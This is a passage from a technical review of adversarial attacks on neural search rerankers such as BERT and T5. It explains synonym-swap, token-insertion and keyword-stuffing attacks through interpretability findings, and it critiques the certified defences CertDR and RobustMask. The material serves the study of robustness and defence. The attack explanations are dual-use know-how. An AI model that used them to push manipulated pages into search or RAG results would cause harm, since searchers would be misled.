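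MacAvaney and colleagues ran both kinds of test on several rankers, using the 43 queries of the 2019 track. For the edits, they applied a fixed change to each of about 9,260 judged passages and compared the scores before and after. The result is the share of passages whose score clearly rose minus the share whose score clearly fell, so it lies between −1 and +1. A change counts as clear if it exceeds the typical gap between neighbouring results in the top ten. The table gives the results for BM25, BERT and a T5 cross-encoder of the monoT5 type.

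| Edit to the passage | BM25 | BERT, all | BERT, relevant only | T5, all | T5, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with the query text | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| Add a non-relevant sentence at the end | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.43 | +0.27 |
| Add words from predicted queries at the end | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.47 | −0.63 |
| Remove punctuation and words such as "the" | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.26 | −0.83 | −0.81 |
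| Reduce words to their base forms | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.85 |

The models are also sensitive to small changes that gradient search did not choose. Reducing words to their base forms, for example "vaccines" to "vaccine", rarely changes what a passage is about, but it clearly lowered the T5 model's score for at least 59 per cent of passages. BERT was less sensitive to word forms, but removing punctuation and function words tended to raise its scores for non-relevant passages (+0.34) and lower them for relevant ones.

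Most edits that damaged a text lowered its score, which is reasonable. An attacker has to find the exceptions, so a successful attack shows that exceptions exist for most documents, but not that they affect many ordinary rankings.

### How BM25 scores a document

Much of the independent evidence compares cross-encoders with BM25, whose formula is simple enough to work through by hand:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w \in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{c_w\,(k+1)}{c_w+k\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

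Here $c_w$ is the number of times the query word $w$ occurs in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average document length in the collection. The constant $k$ controls how quickly repeated words lose value, and $b$ controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. A simple version is $\ln(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$.

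Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages, of which 10 contain "flu" and 100 contain "cheap". The IDF is ln(100) = 4.6 for "flu" and ln(10) = 2.3 for "cheap", so the rarer word counts twice as much. With $k = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, one occurrence of "flu" adds 4.6 to the score of a page of average length. A second brings the total for that word to 6.1 and a third to 6.9, so each repetition adds less than the last. In a page twice as long as the average, a single "flu" adds only 3.7.

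A synonym of a query word adds nothing to a BM25 score, so a one-for-one synonym swap can raise the score only by bringing in a query word. For the query "cheap flu vaccine", replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" would lower the page's score by 2.3 points, and replacing "winter" with "wintertime" would leave it unchanged.

### Exact matches with query words

The attacks suggest that BERT scores a text higher when query words are added to it. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues found to promote texts came from the query, and repeating query words raised the rank of almost every text that Wu and colleagues attacked.

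Tests on unedited passages confirm that the number of query words matters in ordinary rankings. MacAvaney and colleagues paired passages of equal length, one containing more query words than the other. BM25 always scored the passage with more query words higher, for a result of +1.00. BERT's result was +0.54 and the T5 model's was +0.52.

In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2022) interpret similar evidence differently. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on retrieval axioms, which are rules that a good ranking function should obey. For each axiom, they collected documents from real search results and checked whether DistilBERT scored them in the prescribed order. They compared it with query likelihood, an older method that, like BM25, relies on word counts. The last column shows how often the axiom's order agreed with human relevance labels, where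 labels were available.

| Axiom: a document should score higher if it has | Query likelihood (%) | DistilBERT (%) | Agrees with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More query words | 99 | 61 | 91 |
| Rarer query words | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Fewer words that are not in the query | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Query words closer together | 39 | 41 | 18 |
| Other words closer in meaning to the query | 49 | 50 | 44 |

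DistilBERT's result of 61 per cent on 119,690 pairs is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, although Câmara and Hauff consider its results close to chance and conclude that it has learned nothing related to the axioms. The 61 per cent also fits the *ABNIRML* result, where a value of +0.54 means that BERT scored the passage with more query words clearly higher in 54 to 77 per cent of pairs.

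The axioms are also a poor standard in this collection. Only the two about the number and rarity of query words agreed with the labels in well over half of cases, and the figure for rarity comes from 11 examples. DistilBERT broke the axioms far more often than query likelihood did but ranked documents better, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263.

The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* describes a later attempt to explain neural rankings by combining axioms. The attempt failed for pairs of documents with similar scores. These pairs matter most in a word-substitution attack, because a document rises in the ranking by passing the documents scored just above it.

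More detailed evidence comes from inside the models. Each layer of BERT contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights that determine how much information the token's vector takes from each of the other tokens. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) looked for the heads that pass information about matching words to the final score. They studied a 12-layer version of MiniLM, a small cross-encoder that is also the target in several attack experiments.

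Their method, path patching, compares two nearly identical texts, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada." and the same sentence with "Quebec." added at the end. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the shorter text and save the output of every head.
2. Do the same for the longer text.
3. Run the shorter text again, but replace one head's output with its output for the longer text. Hold everything else fixed except the part of the model that might receive this head's information.
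4. Pass on the new value of that receiving part and measure how much the relevance score changes.

If the score moves most of the way to the longer text's score, the head carries much of the information about the extra word. This shows that the head affects the score, which a correlation would not show.

Lu and colleagues found 13 attention heads, mostly in the first eight layers, that connect query words with matching words in the document. The total weight these heads gave to a repeated word rose sharply with its first occurrence and only slightly with later ones, much as in BM25. Four heads in a late layer then collect the results in the [CLS] token, whose vector determines the score. Three of these four give more weight to rarer query words.

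The model seems to store each word's rarity in its word vector. The strongest pattern in the table of these vectors correlated with IDF at −0.71. When Lu and colleagues edited this pattern to make a query word appear rarer, a text consisting only of that word usually scored higher, and making the word appear more common had the opposite effect.

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for MiniLM using different methods. They ranked its heads by how much each helped to distinguish relevant passages from non-relevant ones, averaged over several collections. Eight of the top ten are among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues identified. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues also found that two versions of BERT, including the base size that Wu and colleagues attacked, have heads that match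 identical words.

These heads can respond to shared vocabulary even when a passage is irrelevant. They gave much more weight to matching words in relevant passages than in randomly chosen ones, but the difference was smaller when the irrelevant passages came from BM25 and therefore shared many words with the query. In BERT-large, the two heads that stood out most in the comparison with random passages no longer stood out when BM25 passages were used.

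Adding another copy of a query word to a passage can lower its score, at least in a bi-encoder. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) introduced this kind of intervention to search models, using a six-layer bi-encoder called TAS-B. Van Marken and Petcu (2025) repeated the study in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* and traced the effect of an added query word mainly to three attention heads. They then appended the same query word to passages repeatedly. BM25 would have raised the score with every copy, but here the score fell in about 8 per cent of cases after a second copy and in about 39 per cent after an eleventh.

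These models therefore rely partly on exact matching to rank ordinary text. This is usually sensible, since the document with more query words was the relevant one in 91 per cent of the labelled pairs. Attacks that add query words exploit this reliance, because an attacker can easily add them without making the document more relevant.

The model can also rely on this clue too much. BERT scored the query's own text clearly higher than 96 to 98 per cent of the passages that judges had rated relevant. The query does not answer itself, so this is a mistake in most searches. Demonstrating it requires no gradients or new relevance judgments. Someone searching for a website by name may want a near-exact match, but few MS MARCO questions are of this kind.

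### Closeness in meaning

Most of the words PRADA inserts are not in the query, so exact matching explains few of its successes. A model that also counts related words as matches could explain more of these successes.

Lu and colleagues tested related words by adding "Toronto." to the sentence about Quebec instead of a second "Quebec." The same four late heads produced the effect, and the importance of each head was almost perfectly correlated between the two tests (0.9996). The weights in the 13 matching heads also varied with similarity in meaning. Their average correlation with the similarity of the two words' vectors was 0.50, compared with 0.13 for other heads.

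Lu and colleagues therefore describe the model as computing a soft term frequency. Each document word counts towards a query word in proportion to how similar they are, instead of counting as one or zero. Suppose the model matches "affordable" to the query word "cheap" with a strength of 0.5 and "inexpensive" with a strength of 0.8. If we ignore repetition and length and use the IDF of 2.3 from the earlier example, replacing "affordable" with "inexpensive" raises the score by 2.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.69, whereas BM25 would give both words zero.

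A BERT-style reranker is open to synonym attacks because words that are close in meaning to a reader may not be close in the model's vectors. PRADA takes its candidate substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, so a reader will often accept them as equivalent to the original words. In the ranker's own vectors, however, one candidate may be much closer to a query word than another, so the attacker can choose the one that the ranker matches most strongly. The query center of Karmakar and colleagues is an even more direct case, since they choose it for its closeness to the query.

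Soft matching can also raise a page's score for words that are related to the query but don't help answer it. For example, mentioning Toronto does not make a page a better answer to a question about Quebec. Ordinary word vectors place different cities, and even opposites, close together. If the ranker's vectors do the same, an edit that adds such a word could raise the page's score while making the page less accurate.

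To check how much of MiniLM's scoring this account explains, Lu and colleagues predicted the model's scores from the weights of the 13 matching heads and the rarity of each query word. They fitted one linear formula for each query length, using 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 collections. On pairs not used for fitting, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.

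The formula was less successful at ranking. Its average nDCG@10 was 0.451, or 88 per cent of the cross-encoder's 0.510. But a formula fitted to random numbers reached 0.350, or 69 per cent, because every list contained only BM25's top ten results, which score fairly well in any order. BM25 scored 0.527, slightly better than the cross-encoder.

Vast and colleagues give a different account. In all three of their cross-encoders, heads in the early and middle layers mainly matched identical words, while heads in later layers matched different but related words. By the later layers, each token's vector also reflects its context. Swapping a word could therefore affect the score both by directly changing a match with the query and by changing how the model represents the surrounding words.

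Tests on unedited text also show that the models use more than word counts. MacAvaney and colleagues paired passages that contained each query word equally often but differed in relevance. BERT (+0.34) and the T5 model (+0.41) tended to score the more relevant passage higher, while BM25 did not (−0.03). In Câmara and Hauff's experiment, DistilBERT also outperformed query likelihood when the query and the relevant document shared few words. DistilBERT's chance-level result on the axiom about meaning probably reflects a problem with the axiom more than with the model, since the axiom relied on ordinary GloVe vectors and agreed with the relevance labels less than half the time.

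Soft matching could plausibly explain many successful synonym swaps, but nobody has yet linked it to individual swaps. A simple test would compare the swaps that PRADA kept with those it rejected. If soft matching is the cause, the accepted words should be closer to the query's words in the ranker's own vectors than the words they replaced.

Some evidence suggests that successful swaps do not work only by adding words closer in meaning to the query. In PRADA's example about the government of Japan, changing "constitutional" to "constitution" might strengthen the match with "government", but changing "it" to "he" is hard to explain this way. PRADA's swaps also transferred poorly to other rerankers, although words closer in meaning to the query should have helped there too. Many of the swaps probably worked because of details of one model's vectors that other models do not share.

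### Place in the document

Wang and colleagues found that tokens at the start of a document had by far the most effect on BERT. BM25 ignores word order, and Lu and colleagues' formula has no term for position either, although the weights it sums could vary with position.

The best independent evidence comes from shuffling a passage's sentences, which keeps every word and nearly all the local context but moves the answer. Shuffling lowered BERT's scores more often than it raised them (−0.13), and the effect was somewhat larger for relevant passages (−0.18). MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that the model may favour answers near the start, or that it may respond to how topics follow one another. If relevant passages usually begin with the answer, shuffling will normally move it further back, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

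Shuffling all the words had a much larger effect, −0.66 for relevant passages. Local word order therefore seems to matter more than sentence order, at least in short passages. The effect is much smaller than in the attack, where five tokens at the start could move a page most of the way down the list. But the measurements are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues chose new tokens for each position, while the shuffling test only rearranges the passage's own text.

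The position of an added query word also affected how TAS-B processed it. When van Marken and Petcu added the word at the end of a passage, the information needed to reproduce its effect came partly from earlier occurrences of the same word, but when they added it at the start, nearly all of that information came from the new word. They infer that the model gives more importance to a word's first occurrence. This could make edits at the start more effective, but TAS-B encodes documents separately from the query, so the result may not hold for cross-encoders.

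Evidence from ordinary text suggests that BERT's relevance scores depend somewhat on the order of the text, but not that a document's opening words generally determine its score. Dependence on order may not be an error, since readers may also prefer a page that answers their question right away.

### Words unrelated to the query

The words "tornadoes" and "hurricane" promoted documents for many different queries, which neither exact nor soft matching explains. In a matching model, a document word helps only if it resembles a word in the query, and no word resembles both "lymphoma in dogs" and "illinois state tax". The rarity of "tornadoes" does not explain the effect either, because BM25 considers the rarity of query words only. Part of BERT's score must therefore depend on the document's words almost regardless of the query.

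The path-patching study was not designed to find such a part. Lu and colleagues traced the effects of adding query words or related words, so they could detect only components that respond to those words. They note that their formula may miss, among other things, nonlinear effects, other heads, the layers between the heads, and knowledge from pre-training. About 29 per cent of the variation in scores remains unexplained, and some of it could come from responses unrelated to matching.

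The clearest sign of such responses in ordinary language comes from the test that added a non-relevant sentence to the end of each passage. BERT's score clearly rose more often than it fell (+0.24), as did T5's (+0.43). Length alone can't explain this, because among unedited passages with the same query words, BERT scored the longer ones slightly lower (−0.09). Some of the added sentences may have contained query words, since BM25's scores for non-relevant passages also rose slightly. But BM25 scored relevant passages lower after the addition, while BERT scored them higher.

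Adding text about the query did not reliably raise scores either. When MacAvaney and colleagues appended words from queries that another model had predicted for the passage, BERT's scores fell more often than they rose, while BM25's rose. The form of the added text may matter, because a list of search terms looks less like normal writing than a full sentence.

The effect of demoting tokens such as "acceptable" might have a different explanation. Vast and colleagues found attention heads in MiniLM that respond more strongly when a document is not relevant. They then blocked all attention except that of the [CLS] token to itself. The more weight [CLS] gave to itself, the higher the predicted relevance of an unrelated document (correlation 0.92). They suggest that MiniLM treats a document as relevant unless it finds signs to the contrary. In such a model, a single misleading token could act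 as a false sign of non-relevance and lower the rank of a relevant document.

This is only a conjecture for Wang and colleagues' attack. The experiment used one query and one document, and the attack targeted BERT-base, which only partly has such heads and showed no consistent relationship in the blocking test. A more direct test would be to put "acceptable" in front of relevant passages and measure how these heads respond.

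The origin of the unexplained responses is also unknown. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including Lu and colleagues', describe what a finished reranker computes but not how it learns to do so during fine-tuning. Testing Wang and colleagues' recurring tokens on several checkpoints from BERT's fine-tuning would show when the model starts to respond to them.

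## A defence with a mathematical guarantee against synonym swaps

A ranker that withstands PRADA may still fail against an attack that searches more thoroughly, since PRADA makes one pass through the text and tries one synonym per word. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no attack limited to a given class of edits can succeed. Wu and colleagues, who developed PRADA, also built CertDR, the first certified defence for neural rankers, which they describe in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. CertDR protects only against synonym swaps, and in their tests the guarantee held for at most 15.5 per cent of queries.

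### Certified top-K robustness

The guarantee concerns the top of the list because few searchers look further down. Wu and colleagues cite click-through rates of 36.4 per cent for the first search result, 12.5 per cent for the second and 2.2 per cent for the tenth. A ranker has certified top-K robustness for a query if no allowed set of word swaps can lift a document from below rank $K$ into the top $K$. If $S_d$ contains every version of document $d$ that the attacker could produce, the requirement is

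$$\mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d') > K \quad \text{for every } d \text{ ranked below } K \text{ and every } d' \in S_d$$

Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace every word of the document with any member of that word's synonym set. If each word of a 58-word passage had ten options, counting the word itself, the passage would have $10^{58}$ versions. That is too many to score one by one, so the proof has to cover them all without listing them.

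### Averaging over random synonyms

CertDR doesn't try to prove anything about BERT's own scores. It replaces them with an average that changes less when someone swaps a word. For each document, it makes many copies and replaces every word in each copy with a random member of that word's perturbation set, a list of its $J$ nearest synonyms that can include the word itself. BERT scores the copies, and their mean is the document's smoothed score:

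$$\bar{f}(q,d) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \Pi_d}\left[f(q,R)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a random copy, $\Pi_d$ is the distribution of such copies, and $f$ is BERT's score, which must lie between 0 and 1.

This technique, randomised smoothing, comes from image classification. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted it to synonym swaps in text classifiers, using the most common label across the copies. A ranker has to order documents, so CertDR averages the copies' scores instead.

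Suppose "cheap", "inexpensive" and "affordable" share a perturbation set made up of these three words, and BERT scores a page 0.3 with "cheap", 0.8 with "inexpensive" and 0.4 with "affordable". An attacker targeting BERT directly would replace "cheap" with "inexpensive" and gain 0.5. Under smoothing, each word appears in a third of the copies whichever one the page contains, so the smoothed score is 0.5 before and after the swap.

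### The limit on what an attack can gain

Most perturbation sets overlap only partly, so a swap can still change the average somewhat. If $T_w$ is the perturbation set of word $w$ and $S_w$ is its synonym set, the word's overlap is

$$o_w = \frac{1}{|T_w|} \, \min_{v \in S_w} |T_v \cap T_w|$$

The minimum comes from the synonym whose set has the least in common with the original word's set. If "cheap" has ten words in its set, and the fewest it shares with any synonym's set is nine, its overlap is 0.9.

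Wu and colleagues prove that an attack can raise the smoothed score by at most one minus the product of the overlaps:

$$\bar{f}(q,d') \leq \bar{f}(q,d) + 1 - \prod_{j} o_{w_j}$$

The product runs over all the words that the attacker may change. If the attacker may change only some of them, it runs over those with the smallest overlaps.

The published proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but a counting argument gives the same limit. A random copy of the altered document could also have come from the original if the random word at each altered position belongs to both perturbation sets. The random words are independent, so the probability of this is at least the product of the overlaps. Both documents produce each of these shared copies equally often, so the shared copies add the same amount to both averages, and only the remaining copies can make the averages differ. In the worst case, the ranker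 scores all the remaining copies of the altered document 1 and those of the original 0, and the gain equals the share of remaining copies.

The argument requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size, because otherwise the two documents do not produce the shared copies equally often. Suppose a word has a set of five, and its only synonym has a set of ten that includes those five. The overlap is 5/5 = 1, so the formula would allow no gain from the swap. But if a ranker gives 1 to copies with the five extra words and 0 to the others, the swap raises the average score from 0 to 0.5.

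To meet the condition, Ye and colleagues first link words into groups through chains of synonyms. In a group of fewer than 100 words, every word gets the whole group as its perturbation set, so all overlaps within the group are 1. In a larger group, every word gets the 100 nearest members. The CertDR paper refers to this synonym network but describes a simpler rule, which takes the $J$ nearest words from each word's own synonym set. Under that rule, the perturbation sets could differ in size whenever a word has fewer than $J$ synonyms, so the guarantee depends on the code following Ye and colleagues' construction.

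Wu and colleagues also prove that this is the lowest possible limit without more information about the ranker. They construct a ranker that reaches it by giving high scores to exactly the copies that only the altered document can produce. BERT is unlikely to behave this way, so real attacks should gain less than the limit allows.

### Turning the limit into a certificate

An attacker who edits a document below rank $K$ does not change the scores of the documents above it. The document at rank $K$ is therefore safe if its lead over the next one exceeds the largest possible gain. With $o_d$ for the limit on document $d$, the test is

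$$\bar{f}(q,d_K) - \bar{f}(q,d_{K+1}) - \max_{d \text{ below } K} o_d > 0$$

Suppose the attacker can change three words, with overlaps of 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. The product is 0.855, so the limit is 0.145. If the tenth document has a smoothed score of 0.7 and the eleventh has 0.4, the test succeeds, because an attack could raise the eleventh to at most 0.545. If the attacker can instead change ten words, each with an overlap of 0.9, the product falls to 0.349 and the limit rises to 0.651. The test then fails, because the limit exceeds the 0.3 gap between the two scores.

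Longer texts make this worse. BERT reads about 385 words of a typical MS MARCO document. Even if each had an overlap of 0.998, the limit would be 0.54. A certificate is therefore realistic only when nearly all the words have an overlap of 1, because they either have no synonyms or belong to a small group.

CertDR cannot compute the exact averages, so it estimates them from 1,000 random copies per document and allows for sampling error. The formula of Ye and colleagues, with $n$ copies and a risk $\alpha$ of issuing a wrong certificate, gives

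$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln 2}{2n}} = 0.086 \quad \text{for } n = 1000,\ \alpha = 0.05$$

In the example with three words, the gap exceeds the limit by 0.155, which is more than this error. If the gap were 0.2, it would exceed the limit by 0.055, which is less than the error, so CertDR would not issue the certificate. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

The term $\ln 2$ allows for errors in two averages, those at ranks $K$ and $K+1$. But the guarantee covers every document ranked below $K$, and any of their averages could be too low by chance. Allowing for errors in the averages of all 100 documents would raise the margin from 0.086 to 0.123, so the margin used for the published certificates is somewhat too small.

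The test is too strict in one respect, because it combines the score at rank $K+1$ with the largest limit of any lower document. Suppose that in the same example a document at rank 90 scores 0.05 and has a limit of 0.5. An attack could raise its score to at most 0.55, which is below the tenth document's 0.7. The test still subtracts 0.5 from the gap of 0.3, so it does not give a certificate. Adding each document's limit to its own score would avoid this, and the derivation includes that version as an intermediate step.

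### How many queries CertDR could certify

Wu and colleagues applied CertDR to BERT, Duet and BM25 on 200 queries from each MS MARCO collection, with 100 candidates per query. The table shows the percentage of queries they could certify at five values of $K$.

| K | BERT, documents | Duet, documents | BM25, documents | BERT, passages | Duet, passages | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
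| 1 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

On documents, BERT's certificate held for 31 of the 200 queries at $K=1$ and six at $K=10$. The test has an error risk of up to 5 per cent for each query, so 200 queries could in principle produce ten wrong certificates, more than the six issued at $K=10$. The actual number is probably much lower because the error formula uses a conservative inequality.

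A query can fail at $K=4$ and succeed at $K=5$ because the first test depends on the gap between the fourth and fifth passages, and the second on the gap between the fifth and sixth. The figure for BERT on passages doubles from 7.5 to 15.0 per cent because, for many queries, only the second gap was large enough.

BM25 and Duet usually did worse than BERT, which Wu and colleagues attribute to BERT's pre-training. But the limit on an attack's gain depends only on the words in the documents, so it is the same for every ranker. The rankers' results in the table differ only because they put different documents below rank $K$ and have different gaps between their smoothed scores. BM25's scores have no fixed maximum, so they first have to be mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping affects the gaps. BM25's low figures are therefore no evidence that synonym swaps move its rankings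 more than BERT's.

Classifiers are probably also easier to certify because the gaps between neighbouring documents in a ranking are small. A classifier often gives one label nearly all the votes, while neighbouring documents may be about equally relevant. Ye and colleagues certified a BERT classifier's correct label for 87.35 per cent of film reviews, even though the attacker could change every word. They also accepted only synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 in PRADA, which leaves the attacker fewer choices.

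### The loss in ranking quality

Replacing words with random synonyms makes text harder to rank. Wu and colleagues measured the loss with MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank of the first relevant result in the top ten. On the document collection, ordinary BERT scored 0.4428. Averaging its scores over randomly altered copies of the text reduced this to 0.2259, because BERT had not been trained on such garbled text. Training BERT on documents with random synonyms raised the smoothed ranker's score to 0.3635, still 18 per cent below the original.

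Two re-runs on passages also found losses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, measured a fall from 34.3 to 31.9 on the scale of 100, or 7 per cent. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) reported a fall in MRR@10 from 0.3831 to 0.3202, or 16 per cent. In that second re-run, undefended BERT scored 0.3225 after an attack on nine passages per query, about the same as CertDR with no attack. For a search engine used mainly to find the right answer, the defence therefore did about as much harm as the attack. MRR does not measure other harm that a promoted page may do, such as misleading readers.

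The size of the perturbation sets controls this trade-off. Larger sets usually overlap more, which lowers the limit on an attack's effect, but they also include words further from the original meaning. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum size from 20 to 100 words in a simpler classifier, the share of reviews they could certify rose from 65.6 to 81.2 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered text barely fell. Raising the maximum to 1,000 words reduced accuracy from 88.1 to 67.5 per cent and the certified share to 65.1 per cent.

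CertDR also takes far more computation than an ordinary reranker. Averaging the scores of 1,000 copies of each of 100 candidates requires 100,000 runs of BERT per query, instead of 100. A search engine might need fewer copies to rank the documents, but the sampling error would then be too large for most certificates.

### What the 40 per cent under PRADA means

Wu and colleagues also attacked BERT with PRADA and compared CertDR with a simpler defence, random-synonym training. Random-synonym training adds two copies of each training document, with some words replaced by random synonyms, and trains the ranker as usual. According to *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, this was the first use of such data augmentation to defend neural rankers. The table shows PRADA's success rate in per cent.

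| Defence | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Random-synonym training | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| CertDR, certified queries only | 40.0 | 57.4 |

The table doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that CertDR defends better than random-synonym training, because the first two rows cover all 200 queries and the last covers only those that CertDR could certify. It certified six queries (3.0 per cent) for documents, with $K=10$, and 30 (15.0 per cent) for passages, with $K=5$.

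The passage success rate of 57.4 per cent fits these counts, since PRADA attacks nine texts per query and 30 queries would give 155 successes in 270 attacks. The document success rate of 40.0 per cent does not fit six queries, because no whole number of successes in 54 attacks gives that rate. Eighteen successes in 45 attacks would, so perhaps only five queries counted. Either way, the document rate is based on about 50 attacks, and their results are not independent because documents attacked for the same query compete with mostly the same rivals.

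The certified queries also have an unusually large gap below rank $K$ and few words that an attacker could exploit, so PRADA might have succeeded less often on them even without a defence. A fair comparison would test all three rankers on the same queries and include CertDR's results on the other 194 or so, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

The success rate counts any rise in rank, while CertDR's certificate only rules out entry into the top ten. The 40.0 per cent is therefore consistent with the guarantee but does not test it. A direct test would count how many attacked documents reached the top ten for certified queries. That count should be zero if the certificates are correct and PRADA uses only permitted synonyms, but the paper does not report it.

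Some of CertDR's resistance must come from its training, which uses random synonyms much as the simpler defence does. No experiment separates the effect of this training from that of averaging. Random-synonym training alone reduces ranking quality much less than CertDR does. In the re-run on 1,000 passage queries, it lowered PRADA's success rate from 92.1 to 63.2 per cent and MRR@10 only from 0.3831 to 0.3705. PRADA's success rate against CertDR in that re-run was 56.9 per cent, again on certified queries only.

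### Edits outside the guarantee

CertDR's proof compares the original and altered documents position by position, so both must have the same number of words. Inserting a word shifts every later word by one position, and the limit no longer holds. The guarantee therefore does not cover the single-word insertions of Karmakar and colleagues, the tokens that Wang and colleagues added, or attacks such as IDEM that add whole sentences. It also does not cover character edits, because a misspelling like "aruy" is not in the synonym set of "army".

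The guarantee also doesn't cover swaps missing from the defender's synonym list. In the earlier example of a passage about carrying a baby, PRADA replaced "carry" with "wear". A defender whose list doesn't give "wear" as a synonym of "carry" is not guaranteed protection against that swap. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, consider it unrealistic to assume that defenders know the attacker's list. Some attacks allow up to 50 synonyms per word, and others use BERT to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. A defender could use a larger list, but that would lower ranking quality further.

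Permitted swaps can still change the order within the top $K$, or move a document from rank 90 to rank 11 when $K$ is 10. The certificate also assumes that the search engine starts from the original texts. If a publisher optimised a page before the search engine first indexed it, the page may already be in the top ten, and the certificate would not remove it.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

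Zeng and colleagues developed a smoothing method for classifiers that does not need a synonym list. It hides a random selection of words in each copy, using the mask token that BERT already knows from pre-training, and lets the copies vote. If the attacker changed only a few words, many copies will show none of them, and these copies are identical to copies of the original text. With $T$ words in the text, $k$ of them visible and $R$ altered, the probability that a copy shows at least one altered word is

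$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{T}{k}$$

The clinic sentence from the first section has ten words. If three are visible in each copy, $\Delta$ is 0.3 when the attacker changes one word and 0.53 when the attacker changes two. The formula only counts altered positions, so the replacement can be a synonym, a typo or an unrelated word. The method could certify more than half of the texts in a news collection against any change of five words.

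Liu and colleagues adapted this method to ranking in RobustMask. A search up to late 2026 found no other newer certified defence aimed directly at text rerankers. They report certifying 58 per cent of queries at $K=10$, compared with 9.5 per cent for CertDR on passages, but the two guarantees differ. CertDR's holds even if the attacker replaces every word with a synonym. RobustMask's covers any replacement but only for a limited number of words, and a query seems to count as certified even when that number is small.

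RobustMask's main theorem, as printed, also contains an error. It limits the gain in score to $\alpha\beta\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of ways to choose the visible words and $\beta$ is an average score of the altered text. In the clinic sentence, there are 120 ways to choose three visible words out of ten, so by the theorem's limit an attacker who changes one word could gain at most 0.3/120 = 0.0025. But a ranker that gives 1 whenever the altered word is visible, and 0 otherwise, would raise the smoothed score from 0 to 0.3. The error arises because the proof multiplies by the probability of each choice twice. Zeng and colleagues' theorem does not have the extra factor.

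Another problem is that Liu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by sampling from the text they have. Zeng and colleagues can estimate it from the original text because they defend a classifier, where the danger is that the correct label loses votes. An attack on a ranker succeeds by giving the altered text a high score, which the defender can't know in advance. Since the attacker would choose words that make $\beta$ higher than the estimate, the only safe value is 1.

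With both corrections, the limit is $\Delta$. Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20 per cent of candidates in the top ten against changes to 30 per cent of the text, which is 17 words in an average 58-word passage. Even if RobustMask hides 90 per cent of the passage, leaving six words visible, $\Delta$ is 0.89, so the tenth passage would have to lead the eleventh by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaps that large are very unlikely to occur in a fifth of queries. The code may differ from the printed formula, but the certificates are not reliable until someone recomputes them.

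RobustMask may still be useful as a practical defence without a proof. On queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, hiding 90 per cent of the words reduced PRADA's success rate in a top-ten test from 78.6 to 23.8 per cent, and keyword stuffing's from 92.9 to 11.9 per cent. These percentages correspond to counts out of 42, so the test was small. Ranking quality seems to fall only slightly, with MRR@10 dropping from 34.3 to 34.1 for a model trained with 60 per cent of the words hidden. The table with these scores has no figure for 90 per cent, the setting that resisted attacks best.

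### Certificates for related systems

Other recent certificates do not protect the order a text reranker produces. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended certification to attacks such as word insertion, but for text classifiers. A ranker would need a similar extension to resist added words.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for protecting the answers of a language model that uses retrieved passages. The method splits the passages into separate groups, generates an answer from each group and combines the answers. For some questions, it provably guarantees a minimum answer quality even if an attacker has planted a limited number of passages. The guarantee covers the quality of the answer and does not prevent malicious passages from getting through the ranking. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) selects the largest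 set of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another and, when several sets are equally large, prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. An attack on the reranker could therefore still influence which documents the language model receives.

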